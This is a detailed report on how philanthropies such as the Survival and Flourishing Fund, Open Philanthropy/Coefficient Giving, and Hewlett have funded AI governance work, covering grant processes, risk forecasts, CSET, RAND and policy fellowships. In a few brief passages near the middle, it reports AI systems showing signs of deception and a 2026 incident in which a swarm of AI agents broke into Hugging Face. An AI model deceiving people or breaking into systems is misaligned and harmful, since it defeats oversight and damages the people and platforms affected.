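Larks thinks that evaluators have less incentive to be dishonest than in other systems. Some incentive remains, at least in this simple version. If A pretends that the think tank's first $100,000 is worth 7 instead of 10, A funds the law clinic first and B pays for the think tank. A then gives the think tank a second $100,000, and B funds the course. By A's true values, the result is worth 25, compared with 18 when A was honest. The real process uses much smaller steps, and the recommenders discuss their numbers with each other, which should make this harder to get away with.

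### What Tallinn's money has supported

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that twelve recommenders took part that year and that Tallinn expected to give $19.86 million. Six worked on the main track, and three each worked on the "Fairness" and "Freedom" tracks, which had smaller budgets. SFF also added a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's values. Two of the three largest grants went to policy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The table shows the sources of support for some of the governance grants, in thousands of dollars.

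| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 1,508 | 42 | 0 | 71 | 1,621 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 1,037 | 8 | 10 | 28 | 1,083 |
| Safe AI Forum | 545 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 580 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 388 | 66 | 0 | 64 | 518 |
| AI Futures Project | 71 | 352 | 0 | 82 | 505 |
| Brown University AI Governance Lab | 0 | 0 | 326 | 0 | 326 |
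| The Future Society | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 97 |

The tracks changed who got money. Brown's governance lab owed its whole grant to the Fairness recommenders, and the AI Futures Project owed most of its grant to the Freedom recommenders. By contrast, no track chose The Future Society, but it did well enough on average to receive a grant. Every grant on the 2024 list was general support.

Recommenders evaluate the applications, but Tallinn keeps authority over the grants. He agrees to the choice of recommenders, decides how far to trust each one and can adjust the final amounts or make grants that the process did not endorse. The pool of recommenders also overlaps with the pool of applicants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a recommender, a year after that institute received a grant.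 Larks mentions rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest. Expert evaluators with no ties to any applicant would be hard to find in a field this small.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026 and to announce the results in the autumn. Tallinn's priorities now extend well beyond AI, and there are new rounds for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. But about 70 per cent of the money is set aside for the main round, which keeps the Freedom and Fairness tracks.

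Most applicants need a Speculation Grant, a quick early award that guarantees them a place in the round, before any recommender looks at their proposal. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* reports that over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add an applicant who lacks one but rarely do, so an unusual project usually needs a supporter at this stage before a recommender will consider it.

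## Open Philanthropy's case for funding work on catastrophic risk

Open Philanthropy was still deciding whether to make AI risk a priority when it contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's 2015 round. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* describes Open Philanthropy's 2015 report on the subject as a shallow investigation, its first brief look at the area. In that report, Open Philanthropy suggested that a philanthropist could fund research on law, ethics, economics and policy as well as technical safety work. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, explained in two posts why AI would be a major priority for that year. Much of Open Philanthropy's later work on AI governance follows from the reasoning in those posts.

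### A one-in-ten chance by 2036

Karnofsky's argument depends on the chance that transformative AI will arrive soon enough for a funder to care. An effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution is hard to recognise in advance, so Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave three more detailed conditions. AI that met any of them would probably count as transformative:

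- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then transforms the world.
- It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of human workers.
- It could be a surveillance system, a weapon or something similar that transforms the world directly.

None of these requires a machine with a humanlike mind. This breadth matters to the forecast because it leaves many possible routes to transformative AI.

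Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this estimate, and highly confident that it would support a probability of at least 1 per cent.

He had looked at surveys of experts first. The one he thought most useful asked leading researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date they gave for a 10 per cent chance of this was 2024, and the mean was 2034. But he thought most respondents had answered without much thought, so he gave the survey little weight.

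He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They and three others listed the main kinds of reasoning AI still could not do and discussed how researchers might achieve each one. The list was not obviously long, and no item clearly needed decades of trial and error. Together, the group's estimates pointed to 10 per cent or more.

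### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the companion post, Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing a cause.

On importance, he named two dangers that could be global in scale. One was misuse, in which a dictator or terrorist obtains an enormously powerful technology that AI helped develop. The other was an accident, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal in ways that nobody noticed during testing. He thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, since people would take precautions, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He ranked lost jobs and inequality lower because he expected them to develop gradually, be less extreme and attract more attention from others.

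If a cause has only a one-in-ten chance of being relevant within 20 years, its value is divided by ten. AI would still be worth more than another cause if its stakes were more than ten times as large and the two were otherwise equal. Open Philanthropy had already considered changes to American policy worth the equivalent of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Karnofsky thought the stakes in AI were large enough to make up for the discount even when compared with those changes.

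Karnofsky also considered the cause highly neglected. Only a few organisations worked on these risks, and most had ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Elon Musk had turned his attention and significant funding to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He wanted more institutions with policy expertise to work through possible scenarios and decide how governments, companies and researchers should respond to each.

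Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. By 2016 he had come to believe that some technical problems were worth working on immediately. He also argued that philanthropy is well suited to supporting a field slowly, because trained people remain useful even if their first projects prove irrelevant. Few grants were ready to make, so he committed more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other cause.

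Karnofsky was more hesitant about policy. He thought government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or even harmful, since it could slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He worried that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to publicise it, which would make premature regulation more likely. But he thought exaggerated media coverage had already created that danger, and that careful analysis might reduce it. He was willing to fund analysts even if they ended up arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future.

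Open Philanthropy judges governance grants by their effect on transformative AI because it thinks most of the cause's importance lies there. Its AI grants belong to a portfolio based on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. According to Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of terms*, its staff often ask how much a grant on global catastrophic risks would reduce the chance of an event that endangers billions of people. Less advanced technology can still qualify, and Muehlhauser gives the example of fairly limited AI systems that automate parts of American and Russian nuclear command and cause an unintended war.

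### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

Muehlhauser opens his 2020 account of the governance programme with a success in nuclear security. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger, for which Ash Carter and his colleagues wrote a report. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

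The foundations may deserve less credit than this suggests. Muehlhauser quotes a later account, co-written by Carter, in which the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. But Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" and recalled building a consensus among senators within about a month. The grant probably helped the bill pass sooner or with more support, but the senators might well have proposed something like it anyway.

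Muehlhauser uses the story to show that governance can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk, not to claim that AI resembles loose warheads. An important difference for a funder is that few people in 1991 doubted that securing the warheads would be good, whereas Muehlhauser could name few AI policies that he was confident would help.

### What a chance of harm does to a grant

Muehlhauser calls a policy aim an intermediate goal if it matters only for its effect on how transformative AI turns out. For example, speeding up AI development might make countries more cooperative by increasing economic growth, or it might leave too little time to make AI safe.

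He illustrates the effect of this sign uncertainty with a $1 million grant that has a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. He then lowers the chance of no effect to 40 per cent and adds a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm. The expected benefit falls to 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

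The table extends his example to other chances of harm.

| Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Chance of no effect | Expected benefit (units) | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 30 | $33,333 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | No expected benefit |

In this example, a 20 per cent chance of harm reduces the expected benefit as much as halving the chance of success would. A funder unwilling to pay more than $40,000 a unit would accept the grant with no chance of harm but reject the one with a 20 per cent chance, even though that grant is twice as likely to help as to hurt. A hits-based funder can therefore tolerate many projects that achieve nothing, but far fewer that do harm. The example assumes that the harm is no larger than the benefit. If the harm were 200 units, a 20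 per cent chance of it would cancel the expected benefit.

The same arithmetic explains why Open Philanthropy would pay for research before choosing policies. If a study could reveal in advance whether the grant with a 20 per cent chance of harm would turn out badly, the funder could cancel the grant in those cases, and the expected benefit would double from 20 units to 40. Real research on the future of AI is much less reliable, so it is worth less, perhaps a lot less.

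### Four kinds of work

In 2020 Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of intermediate goals, because its expectations about them were changing too quickly. Muehlhauser describes four kinds of work that it funded in the meantime:

- Research on how AI may develop and which goals would help, including grants to GovAI.
- Research and advocacy for the few goals that Open Philanthropy already favoured, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems.
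- Field-building, such as scholarships and advice on policy careers.
- Training and advice for governments and companies, including grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and to the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran AI seminars for congressional and executive-branch staff.

Only the advocacy requires the funder to have picked a goal. It is still uncertain whether training and field-building will help or harm, because the people they support have to choose what to do. A better-informed official might use the knowledge to negotiate limits on AI or to race harder against China, and a scholarship holder might go on to speed up AI at a company. Open Philanthropy is betting that informed people who care about the risks will usually choose better than the people who would otherwise hold those jobs. That seems plausible but is hard to check.

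In a 2017 talk, *Potential risks from advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, made a more practical case for growing the field. He admitted that growth might not be the right strategy but said it at least gave the funder something to measure. A funder that measures growth may still end up with a large field and few useful answers.

Muehlhauser listed governance work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, whether or not Open Philanthropy had funded it. The list included data on semiconductor supply chains, proposals for AI-related cooperation, and writings on how to manage competition without causing accidents. He presumed that each had helped only very slightly, and thought that in most cases there was still some chance the work had done harm.

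### From open questions to twelve policies

Open Philanthropy then commissioned the think tank Rethink Priorities to survey experts on which goals they favoured. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports that in October and November 2022 Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Rethink Priorities asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, what overall plan they thought could get humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was.

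The survey defined an intermediate goal as more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. An example from global health would be "develop better/cheaper malaria vaccines." Rethink Priorities first shared the results only with people who requested access. By July 2023, it had opened them to anyone with the link, though rules on sharing still applied.

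A survey like this can show where experts agree and suggest options a funder had missed, but it cannot settle whether a goal would do good, because no respondent had seen transformative AI arrive. Rethink Priorities also chose people who already worked on the problem from a longtermist point of view. Their agreement might come from shared assumptions, and specialists in consumer protection or competition law might have answered quite differently.

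In April 2023, a month after the survey appeared, Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published goals of his own. They fall roughly into four groups:

- **Chips and data centres:** security features on advanced chips, tracking of those chips with licences for large clusters, and ways to shut clusters down quickly.
- **The most capable models:** export controls, licences for developers, security requirements and safety tests.
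- **Government research money:** funding for research on alignment (making AI systems do what their designers intend) and for research on information security.
- **Legal changes:** clearer liability for AI harms, compulsory reporting of some incidents, and an exemption from antitrust rules so that companies can work together on safety.

This differed sharply from Karnofsky's position in 2016, when he feared that regulation would come too early. Muehlhauser still thought that the United States generally regulates too much, but he thought ambitious rules for AI were justified because half of the AI experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The two positions are compatible, since Karnofsky was writing about the AI systems of 2016, which he believed posed few risks.

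Muehlhauser offered the ideas as his own tentative opinions rather than Open Philanthropy's, and did not claim to have solved the problem of sign uncertainty. He warned that any of them might do more harm than good. For example, he wrote in his footnotes that a year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chipmaking and AI research, but now weakly expected them to do net harm because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

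His choices follow a rule that should reduce the risk of harm. He cared more about being able to slow AI down in the most dangerous period than about slowing it down in 2023. Chip tracking, licences and emergency switches all give a government more information or control that it can use later. An unused emergency switch does little damage, but licences and chip tracking burden researchers and involve monitoring from the first day, and a government could abuse them.

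Muehlhauser disclosed that he was also on the board of Anthropic, an AI company that such rules would affect, though he was unpaid and held no shares.

### The request for proposals

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) opened its AI governance request for proposals on 17 July 2024 (JulianHazell, 2024). The call stayed open until January 2026 and covered six areas of work.

| Subject area | Examples of eligible work |
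|---|---|
| Technical AI governance | Tests of models, oversight of computing power, protection of trained models from theft |
| Policy development | Proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and adopt |
| Frontier company policy | Safety commitments, incident reporting and outside audits at leading AI companies |
| International AI governance | Routes to multilateral agreements and cooperation between major states |
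| Law | Liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI laws |
| Strategic analysis and threat modelling | Forecasts of AI progress and studies of how a disaster could happen |

Muehlhauser's 2020 account focused mainly on which goals would help at all. That question appears mainly in the last row, while most of the other areas concern the details of policies that people already discuss. Coefficient Giving did not require applicants to support those policies, and a project could argue that a proposal was unworkable or unwise. Applicants also had to identify the main ways their own work might do harm.

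Coefficient Giving's first grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it might renew a successful one at a larger size. The work had to have major relevance to catastrophic risk, but applicants could have other concerns. For example, a study of how to audit AI companies might qualify even if its author cared mostly about bias.

Coefficient Giving expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but said that familiarity with the staff's perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances. It preferred researchers with a good track record who worked at or with an established institution, and it discouraged new organisations with broad aims. It also asked whether any of a project's most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. These preferences make wasted money less likely, but they also make it harder for an unknown researcher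 with an unfamiliar view of the problem to get funding.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about hiring at Coefficient Giving, links the end of the call to forecasts that transformative AI will arrive sooner. Staff had not received good applications for many of the gaps they saw, and filling those gaps themselves takes far more of their time per dollar than reviewing proposals. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026, covering technical safety as well as governance.

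In 2020 Open Philanthropy did not have a list of goals it trusted. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has plenty of projects in mind but too few people to run them. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists some gaps in the field, including policy work in important countries that funders have neglected.

### The objection that the forecasts are speculative

If transformative AI is centuries away, most of this work is premature. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Karnofsky quotes, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* calls its forecast "very contentious". Karnofsky wrote that estimating the probability might be entirely futile.

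Critics also pointed out that AI researchers had promised too much before. Karnofsky accepted that they had done so in at least one early period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them at the time. But he found that forecasts since the 1970s had been fairly cautious, so he discounted researchers' optimism only somewhat. He also agreed that the evidence for such an extreme event should be fairly strong, but noted that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had both happened within the past 10,000 years, so a third change of that kind was not unthinkable.

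A harder criticism is that anyone can justify almost any project by multiplying a tiny, invented probability by an enormous benefit. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for an impossibly large reward. Karnofsky had made this criticism of work on AI risk himself. He replied that his 10 per cent came from an investigation, and that a longer list of unsolved problems or more pessimistic advisers would have lowered it. He gave 5 per cent or less to other claims that might sound just as likely, such as lab-grown meat competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

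This is a good answer to the charge that Karnofsky invented the number. It is less convincing to people who doubt his judgement, because the most important evidence was a set of private conversations with friends. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* he wrote that he had become more impressed by AI risk and by the effective altruism community over the same few years, and that the two changes were interrelated. He listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations and looked for sceptics to talk to. He requested 35 conversations with AI researchers he did not already know well and got 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to speak to him.

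The forecast will also be hard to prove wrong. If nothing transformative has happened by 2036, that will be consistent with a probability of 10 per cent, or even 50 per cent.

Coefficient Giving no longer has to rely so heavily on arguments about future systems. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that the risks he described did not apply to existing systems. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites systems that outperform human experts on virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens, and that show signs of deception. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that the chief executive, Alexander Berger, was once a bit sceptical of the focus on AI. Smith contrasts that scepticism with an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.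 The break-in was very far from a catastrophe that endangers billions of people, but it is much better evidence of accident risk than Karnofsky had in 2016.

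## Paying for security expertise in Washington: CSET, RAND and fellowships

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises security officials. The grant paid for advisers rather than for any particular advice. It was by far the largest of Open Philanthropy's early grants for AI governance. At $11 million a year, its annual value was nearly nine times that of the two-year grant Open Philanthropy recommended for GovAI.

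Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that if AI keeps improving quickly, governments will face more and more calls to act on it. A large spending decision or a new regulation could then do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Officials would therefore need good technical advice over many years.

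People who could give such advice were scarce. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who helped launch CSET, describes the shortage in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Many CSET job candidates knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

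Officials also have to trust the adviser. A defence official who cannot check a claim about AI will probably judge it partly by who is making it, which gives a former intelligence official an advantage over a philosopher or a charity.

### Danzig's argument and the early grants

Open Philanthropy had already tried this approach on a smaller scale. Muehlhauser lists grants in 2017 and 2018 to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for work by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig had written the report *Technology Roulette* for CNAS, and Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about it.

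Danzig argued that security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A country with the best weapons can still have an accident with them. He also warned of emergent effects, which appear in a whole system but not in any of its parts, and gave the First World War as an example of what can happen when countries adapt to new technology. Open Philanthropy agreed, and thought AI might produce an arms race or a "use it or lose it" first strike, in which a country attacks because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. It believed that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make these dangers much worse.

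A former head of the Navy made this argument for slowing down and taking care, so officials would find it harder to dismiss than the same argument from people outside government.

Muehlhauser's list also includes two grants for Paul Scharre's work at CNAS in 2020, one to the Center for Strategic and International Studies in 2020, and three to the Wilson Center for its AI seminars between 2018 and 2020. He estimated that more than 90 per cent of each grant supported AI governance, so these grants are much easier to classify than, for example, those to the Future of Humanity Institute.

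### The choice of Jason Matheny

CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, a former Assistant Director of National Intelligence who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy spoke to leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, whom it did not name, and concluded that they respected him and thought him credible.

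Matheny had also spent years in global health, contributed to a World Bank book on which health programmes in poor countries deserve priority, and co-founded the charity New Harvest. Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and found him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It thought he combined these qualities with government experience "to a unique degree".

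Many of his founding staff also came from government. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the CIA, Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon. Jamie Baker had spent 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had been an analyst at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and had then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a research affiliate of GovAI.

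Open Philanthropy called the grant an excellent bet but published several reservations. Advanced AI was so poorly understood that it might be too early to give useful advice about it. CSET might also bring on regulation too soon by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, a fear Karnofsky had also expressed in 2016. Any new organisation would run into unforeseen problems. CSET also depended so much on Matheny that Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support if he left.

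He left in 2021 for a post in the Biden White House. CSET had received another $8 million in general support that January, while he was still director, according to Good Ventures. In August Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38,920,000 over three years, again for general support and particularly for work on security and AI. It didn't mention the change of director in its short public explanation. Presumably it reassessed CSET without him and was satisfied, which would be a good sign for a think tank built so much around one person.

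The three grants, all made within three years of CSET's launch, add up to $101.9 million by the funder's figures. According to an article on CSET's website, the last grant was $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's figure, and would keep the centre going through 2025.

### From chips and talent to catastrophic risk

CSET planned to assess technology in the countries that concern American policymakers, to write papers and briefings with practical options, and to train people for policy jobs. Its staff gathered a lot of data, and Murdick ran the data science team. Hannas had long monitored Chinese science through published sources. Zwetsloot ran the AI workforce team, which studied how the United States could get the scientists, engineers and product managers it needed to lead in AI. CSET's analysts also studied the supply chain for advanced computer chips.

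Little of this work appears to be about human extinction. Muehlhauser acknowledges that few people in AI governance share Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI, which he finds understandable because the subject is speculative and beyond most people's planning horizon. He says the CSET and Wilson Center grants matter because they cover subjects likely to affect transformative AI, such as technological competition between great powers.

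The connection is partly a matter of reputation. Officials now want to know who makes the best chips and where the engineers are going. An adviser who answers such questions well will probably be listened to later on a less familiar one, such as whether a new AI system is too dangerous to deploy. Some of the facts are useful for both kinds of question. Muehlhauser's 2023 policy ideas included export controls, tracking of advanced chips and licences for large clusters of them. A government could hardly carry these out without knowing who makes and buys the chips.

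Research on assurance has a more direct connection. Open Philanthropy funded work by Andrew Lohn, partly through a grant to the research organisation RAND, and a report by Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, and her colleagues, both separately from CSET. Muehlhauser wanted better methods, and he wanted more people to appreciate how hard it is to gain high assurance. An officer may need to know whether software that recognises tanks will still recognise them in fog. A safety researcher may need to know whether a far more capable system will behave well in situations that nobody has tested. Both need evidence about what a system does outside its test conditions, and a military that has learned to demand it for the tank software might also demand it for the more dangerous system.

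These links are plausible, but there are many of them. CSET has to win officials' trust on ordinary subjects, keep it for years, be right about transformative AI when it matters, and then persuade people under pressure to act. An excellent paper on engineering visas might not help with any of this. A funder interested only in the near-term subjects could judge the papers alone, but Open Philanthropy was also paying for influence that it might not see for decades.

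### RAND

By 2023 Matheny was president of RAND, which has advised the American military since the 1940s, and Open Philanthropy began to fund his work there. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records a gift of $5.5 million that April for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He used it to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy said it supported the work because Matheny's record at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed it and RAND was well placed to use the money.

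Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes a larger gift that October and mentions another in 2024. Later gifts appear in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, and in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists another gift, for testing AI systems, in an entry copied from the funder's grants database.

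| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme in technology policy; research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, plus RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| 2024, probably July | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
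| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities |

These gifts total $42 million, of which Matheny could allocate $32 million as he chose. Including the $63 million that CSET received while he was its director, Open Philanthropy committed about $105 million to work under his leadership.

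A gift of this kind takes very little of the funder's time. Matheny could start programmes when he saw a need, without writing a proposal for each one, and he knew far more about Washington than most grantmakers did. But Open Philanthropy was relying heavily on its opinion of one man, and outsiders have little to assess except that opinion and a short list of uses. Open Philanthropy counted broad uses, such as the centre for China studies and the support for the graduate school, as work on potential risks from advanced AI, though much of what either does may have nothing to do with AI.

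Canary is much more specific, and other donors paid for most of it. RAND runs it with METR, a nonprofit that develops ways to test what AI systems can do. RAND's *Canary* describes the aim as understanding new risks before developers release their systems. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, a joint initiative of several donors, raised about $38 million for the collaboration. About $17 million of that was for METR, which would leave about $21 million for RAND's work. Open Philanthropy's $10 million came after other donors had backed the project.

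### Fellowships

A think tank's paper is of little use to an official who has no time to read it or whose staff cannot judge whether it is right. Fellowships address this by placing a technical person in the official's office. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for its own technology policy fellowship, focused on AI and biotechnology. It expected most fellows to have no previous experience working in policy.

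Fellows could work in Congress, in an executive agency or at a think tank. Those going to agencies and think tanks first did eight weeks of part-time training, which took about seven hours a week and included a weekend in Washington, and then had two months to find a host. Congressional fellows trained full-time for three weeks and spent another three finding an office. Placements lasted six months for recent graduates and a year for everyone else, and could be doubled.

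Open Philanthropy expected nearly all of them to find a place, because older programmes had more demand than they could meet. In 2019, about 100 congressional offices were interested in 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But an office has little reason to refuse a skilled employee it gets for free, so this demand is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks.

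In January 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first cohort of 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, including grants to some of the hosts and programme costs. Ten fellows went to think tanks and similar organisations, three to executive agencies and two to the Senate. The hosts included the Pentagon's policy office and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Some of the money went to biosecurity, so Open Philanthropy spent less than the total on AI. One fellow helped the health department run its programme of free home COVID tests and masks.

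Zwetsloot ran the fellowship from the start. At CSET he had tried to help technical people who wanted to enter policy, but found very few programmes to send them to. Open Philanthropy agreed to host the project on a trial basis because he had no charity of his own and had never run one. After one cycle the fellowship became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an independent nonprofit, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year.

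In 2023 most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows $70,000, far less than AI companies pay. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to advise donors, reports that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. That record is impressive, but Horizon selects people who want such careers, and some would surely have entered them without the fellowship.

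Horizon's funders have become harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7,527,232 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3,398,603 from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, and their filings name the manager rather than the original donor, so the money could have come from many donors or very few.

Open Philanthropy has also funded smaller fellowships in AI and cybersecurity policy through two grants to Georgetown, of $246,564 and $239,061. Zwetsloot does not regard fellowships as a lasting answer, since they are too small to meet the need and he thinks government should have its own permanent experts.

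### The danger of feeding rivalry

If analysts keep telling American officials how much progress China has made in AI, the officials may decide that the United States has to move faster. Chinese officials can read the same analysis and decide that China has to move faster too. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps each side takes to protect itself look like a threat to the other, and both end up less safe. With AI, both countries would probably spend less time making their systems safe.

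Some of the work above could easily have this effect. Zwetsloot's team at CSET studied how the United States could lead in AI. RAND used the funder's money for a centre on China. And fellows work for their hosts, whose aims may differ a lot from the funder's. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a spokesperson for the House Science Committee said its Horizon fellow was helping to advance priorities that included "promoting innovation and American competitiveness".

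Open Philanthropy had seen this danger before it funded CSET. It reasoned that American officials were already preoccupied with superiority, and that the best remedy was to give them advisers who took accidents and arms races seriously. If funders stayed away, the same officials would get their advice from people who worried less about those risks. Better data may also ease a rivalry if officials have been overestimating the other side.

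This answer depends on the advisers continuing to stress the dangers after they join the security establishment, where there is more demand for ways to win. Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly because it expected him to keep doing this. It had much less control over who would succeed him, or over what a congressional office would do with a good paper on Chinese chipmaking. In the worst case, a grant would do active harm rather than just waste money, and by Muehlhauser's arithmetic that possibility should count heavily against it.

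The grantees have mostly defended their independence. CSET's spokesperson said that it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Zwetsloot said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. These statements address the charge that donors control the work, but not the concern that analysts can help to start an arms race even when they are entirely independent of donors.

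Horizon's neutrality slightly weakens Open Philanthropy's answer. If nobody tells the fellows what to think, they may not argue for caution, and Open Philanthropy has to hope that people who understand the technology will tend to see its dangers.

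## Hewlett and Schmidt: cyber policy and technological competition

Few people in Washington understood both technology and policy, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation began working on this shortage before Open Philanthropy did. It started in 2014, five years before CSET opened, and focused on cybersecurity. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, became involved in AI policy by advising the American government on defence technology. Hewlett mostly funded institutions and let them reach their own policy conclusions. Schmidt has funded scientists, government staff and his own think tank, whose goal is for the United States to win a technological competition with China.

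### A missing field

Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) lists three gaps that a small team at Hewlett had identified. Governments and companies were spending heavily on cybersecurity but mostly reacting to threats, without a framework for long-term policy. Very few people were expert in both technology and policy. Those who were had no community for developing a shared vocabulary, and technologists and policy specialists sometimes distrusted each other.

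Writing a sensible rule on encryption, for example, requires someone who understands both the police and engineers. A police official may want a way to read a suspect's messages, while an engineer knows that criminals could use the same access.

Hewlett decided to build a field rather than support a particular policy. It defined cyber policy to include internet governance, surveillance, privacy and net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike) as well as computer security. This broad definition let existing groups apply for funding without changing their speciality, and probably made it easier for them to take up AI later.

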